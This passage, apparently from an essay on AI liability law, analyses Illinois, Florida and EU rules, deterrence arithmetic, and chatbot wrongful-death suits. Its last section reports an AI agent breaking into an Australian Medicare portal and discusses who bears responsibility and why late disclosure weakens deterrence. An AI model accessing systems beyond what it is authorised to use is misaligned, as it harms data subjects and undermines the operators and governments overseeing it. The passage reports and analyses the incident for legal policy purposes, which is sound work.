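OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Two law professors who specialise in AI liability also criticised it. Anat Lior said that proving intent would be very hard, and Gabriel Weil said developers would get near total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

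SB 3444 would give developers immunity for something they can easily do before anyone is hurt, which leaves them little legal reason to do more. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that under ordinary negligence law, courts usually treat obeying safety rules as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. They advise legislators to be careful about making it sufficient, as SB 3444 would.

Anthropic supported the rival bill, SB 3261, which would require a public safety and child protection plan, reports of safety incidents and outside audits. According to Munis, it would also make developers liable if their model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Neither bill became law. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that OpenAI's preferred bill missed its deadline and went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists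 the rival bill as still in committee that month, with no recorded votes.

Both companies then supported a third bill, SB 315, which the governor signed in July. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours (24 if lives are in immediate danger) and, from 2028, pay for a yearly independent audit. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The law gives victims no new right to sue and leaves unresolved the dispute about who pays for a catastrophe.

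### Florida and the European Union

Florida's attorney general wants to make companies criminally liable when their AI products "aid or abet" crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the product. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. The attorney general's office did not release the full text, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that the office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend to be liable. Legislators cannot consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session.

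The missing liability standard matters more than the list of penalties. If prosecutors had to prove that managers knew of a specific danger and ignored it, a company could avoid punishment by fixing known faults. If they only had to show that a criminal had used the chatbot, even a careful company could be safe only by leaving Florida. Suspension could prevent harm by incapacitating a company, even if it deterred nobody.

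The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these designs. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even if it was not careless. A company that substantially modifies a product also counts as a manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for a wrongly refused loan.

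The directive's rules on evidence are probably its most useful part for deterrence. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can also presume a defect or causal link that seems likely. In most member states, however, manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence is important for AI because developers often do not fully understand their own models. The directive applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so its effect on companies is still unknown.

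### Harm larger than the company

None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. Victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court and could then collect $20 billion at most, so the developer expects to pay

0.01 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $100 million

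A $300 million safeguard would halve the risk and save society $500 million, so the developer ought to buy it. But it would save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cares only about money will not buy it. The table shows how much various legal changes would affect that decision.

| Legal change | Developer expects to pay without the safeguard | Safeguard saves the developer | Does it buy? |
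|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| Victims always win | $200 million | $100 million | No |
| Courts double the damages | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| Full insurance is compulsory | $500 million | $250 million | No |
| Full insurance, and victims always win | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| $400 million fine for having no safeguard, with an 80% chance of detection | $420 million | $370 million | Yes |

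Strict liability would make victims more likely to win, but even if they were certain to win here, the developer could pay only a fifth of the damages because its assets are limited.

*Punitive damages* are payments beyond the victim's loss, meant to punish. If only half of wrongdoers pay, doubling the damages keeps the average payment equal to the harm. A developer that can pay at most $20 billion can pay double damages for harms of up to $10 billion. For a $100 billion harm, doubling the damages adds no deterrence because ordinary damages would already bankrupt the developer.

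Weil has proposed getting around this by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Suppose the model also has a 10% chance of causing such an accident, with $100 million of damage, and victims again win half the time. To cover the missing $900 million of expected harm, the court would have to add $18 billion to the compensation. The developer could pay that, but a court would be very unlikely to award it, because it is 180 times the compensation and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the court awarded nine times the compensation in punitive damages, the safeguard would save the developer only about $25 million more than before.

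Insurance for the full harm would cost $500 million at a fair price, and an insurer that halved the price for a safer model would save the developer $250 million. That saving falls just short of the safeguard's cost because half of all victims would still lose in court. The calculation also assumes that an insurer would check the safeguard and know the risk, but insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes. It is also doubtful that anyone would sell $100 billion of cover. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together can cover roughly $16 billion for one accident.

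Fines imposed before harm occurs deter the most for the least money. The safeguard costs $300 million and already saves the developer $50 million, so the expected fine has to exceed $250 million. If inspectors would notice a missing safeguard 80% of the time, the fine has to exceed about $313 million, which the developer can easily pay. The top penalty for a first violation under Illinois's new law is less than 1/300 of that amount, although the law mostly requires disclosure and does not prescribe safeguards.

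The drawback is that regulators have to decide in advance which safeguards are worth the money, and developers usually know more about their models than regulators do. A regulator that required a $600 million safeguard here would waste $100 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as a reason to keep lawsuits, which can address each case after the facts are known, but they would choose regulation if they could have only one.

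The example is too pessimistic about the richest developers. Investors value a company for its future profits as well as its assets. If they valued the company in the example at $60 billion, and a catastrophe would certainly destroy it, the safeguard would save them an expected $300 million, exactly its cost. Investors value the largest developers at far more than that, so the owners of those companies have much more to lose than a court could seize, provided that customers and governments would abandon a company after a catastrophe.

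### Chatbots and wrongful-death suits

The best evidence on how AI companies respond to being sued comes from cases of harm on a much smaller scale. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI.

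| Date | Pressure on the companies | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI directs users who mention suicide to a helpline and tightens its filters for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August and September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI; the Senate holds a hearing; a federal regulator questions seven companies | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT |
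| October 2025 | California passes a chatbot law; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |

The earliest changes are the easiest to attribute to the lawsuits. Character.AI announced its first measures at about the time Garcia sued, and OpenAI promised parental controls within a week of the Raines' claim, before the regulator wrote to it. But Character.AI said it had already been working on safety for months, and bad publicity also gives a company a reason to bring forward changes it had already planned.

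The most drastic change, closing open-ended chats to minors, is harder to explain by the lawsuits alone. It came a year after the first suit and a day after the senators introduced their bill. Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers in August 2025, after a Reuters investigation and criticism from senators, without facing a wrongful-death suit over a teenager. Publicity and the fear of new laws can evidently be enough to make a company restrict its chatbots.

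State legislators have since continued to propose restrictions on chatbots. Public Citizen's state bill tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists two laws that Tennessee enacted in 2026, one of which bans training chatbots to be manipulative, and similar bills that failed in South Carolina and South Dakota.

The lawsuits also added to the other pressures. Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified at the Senate hearing, and their court filings gave journalists and legislators detailed evidence of what the chatbots had written. ICC investigations seem to help campaigners and national prosecutors in a similar way. The suits plausibly made companies act sooner, though nobody has shown that the changes reduced deaths.

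Other developers may learn less from these cases than they would from a verdict. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims continue and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. But Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable claims settle, which slows the development of the law, although the prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can itself make companies more careful.

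### The Medicare portal

In the chatbot cases, grieving parents found the conversations and sued, but sometimes only the company knows that anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

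Hardly any of the designs in the table would apply, even if Australia adopted them. Neither the strict liability bill nor the shield in SB 3444 would be triggered by minor effects, which are not a catastrophe. Under the EU directive, people can be compensated for destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data that someone merely viewed. An Australian suing for negligence would usually have to show that the breach had harmed them.

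Breaking into a government computer is a crime, but the serious hacking offences generally require someone to know that the access is unauthorised, and a program cannot legally have that knowledge. Australian law does let a court find a company criminally negligent for supervising its "employees, agents or officers" badly, as Stahn notes. An "agent" in that sense is someone who acts for the company, so software probably doesn't count. The rule also applies only to offences for which negligence is enough.

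If a company was running its own agent, it would be both developer and deployer, so it could not blame a customer for poor instructions or missing safeguards. If a customer was running the agent, the customer and the developer could blame each other, and the government would need the agent's logs to determine who was responsible. Ordinary logs can disappear within three months, so late disclosure can delay any penalty and make responsibility harder to establish.

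Late disclosure also affects the first probability in Becker's formula, the chance of detection. Suppose a developer would owe $50 million in penalties for a break-in if the government knew about it, and the government has a 20% chance of finding out by itself. Reporting then costs $50 million, while staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million. To make reporting cheaper, the law would have to add a penalty of more than $200 million for staying silent, or cut the penalty for developers that report promptly to less than $10 million. Illinois's 72-hour deadline sets the right kind of duty, but the maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation would add only $200,000 to the expected cost of silence.
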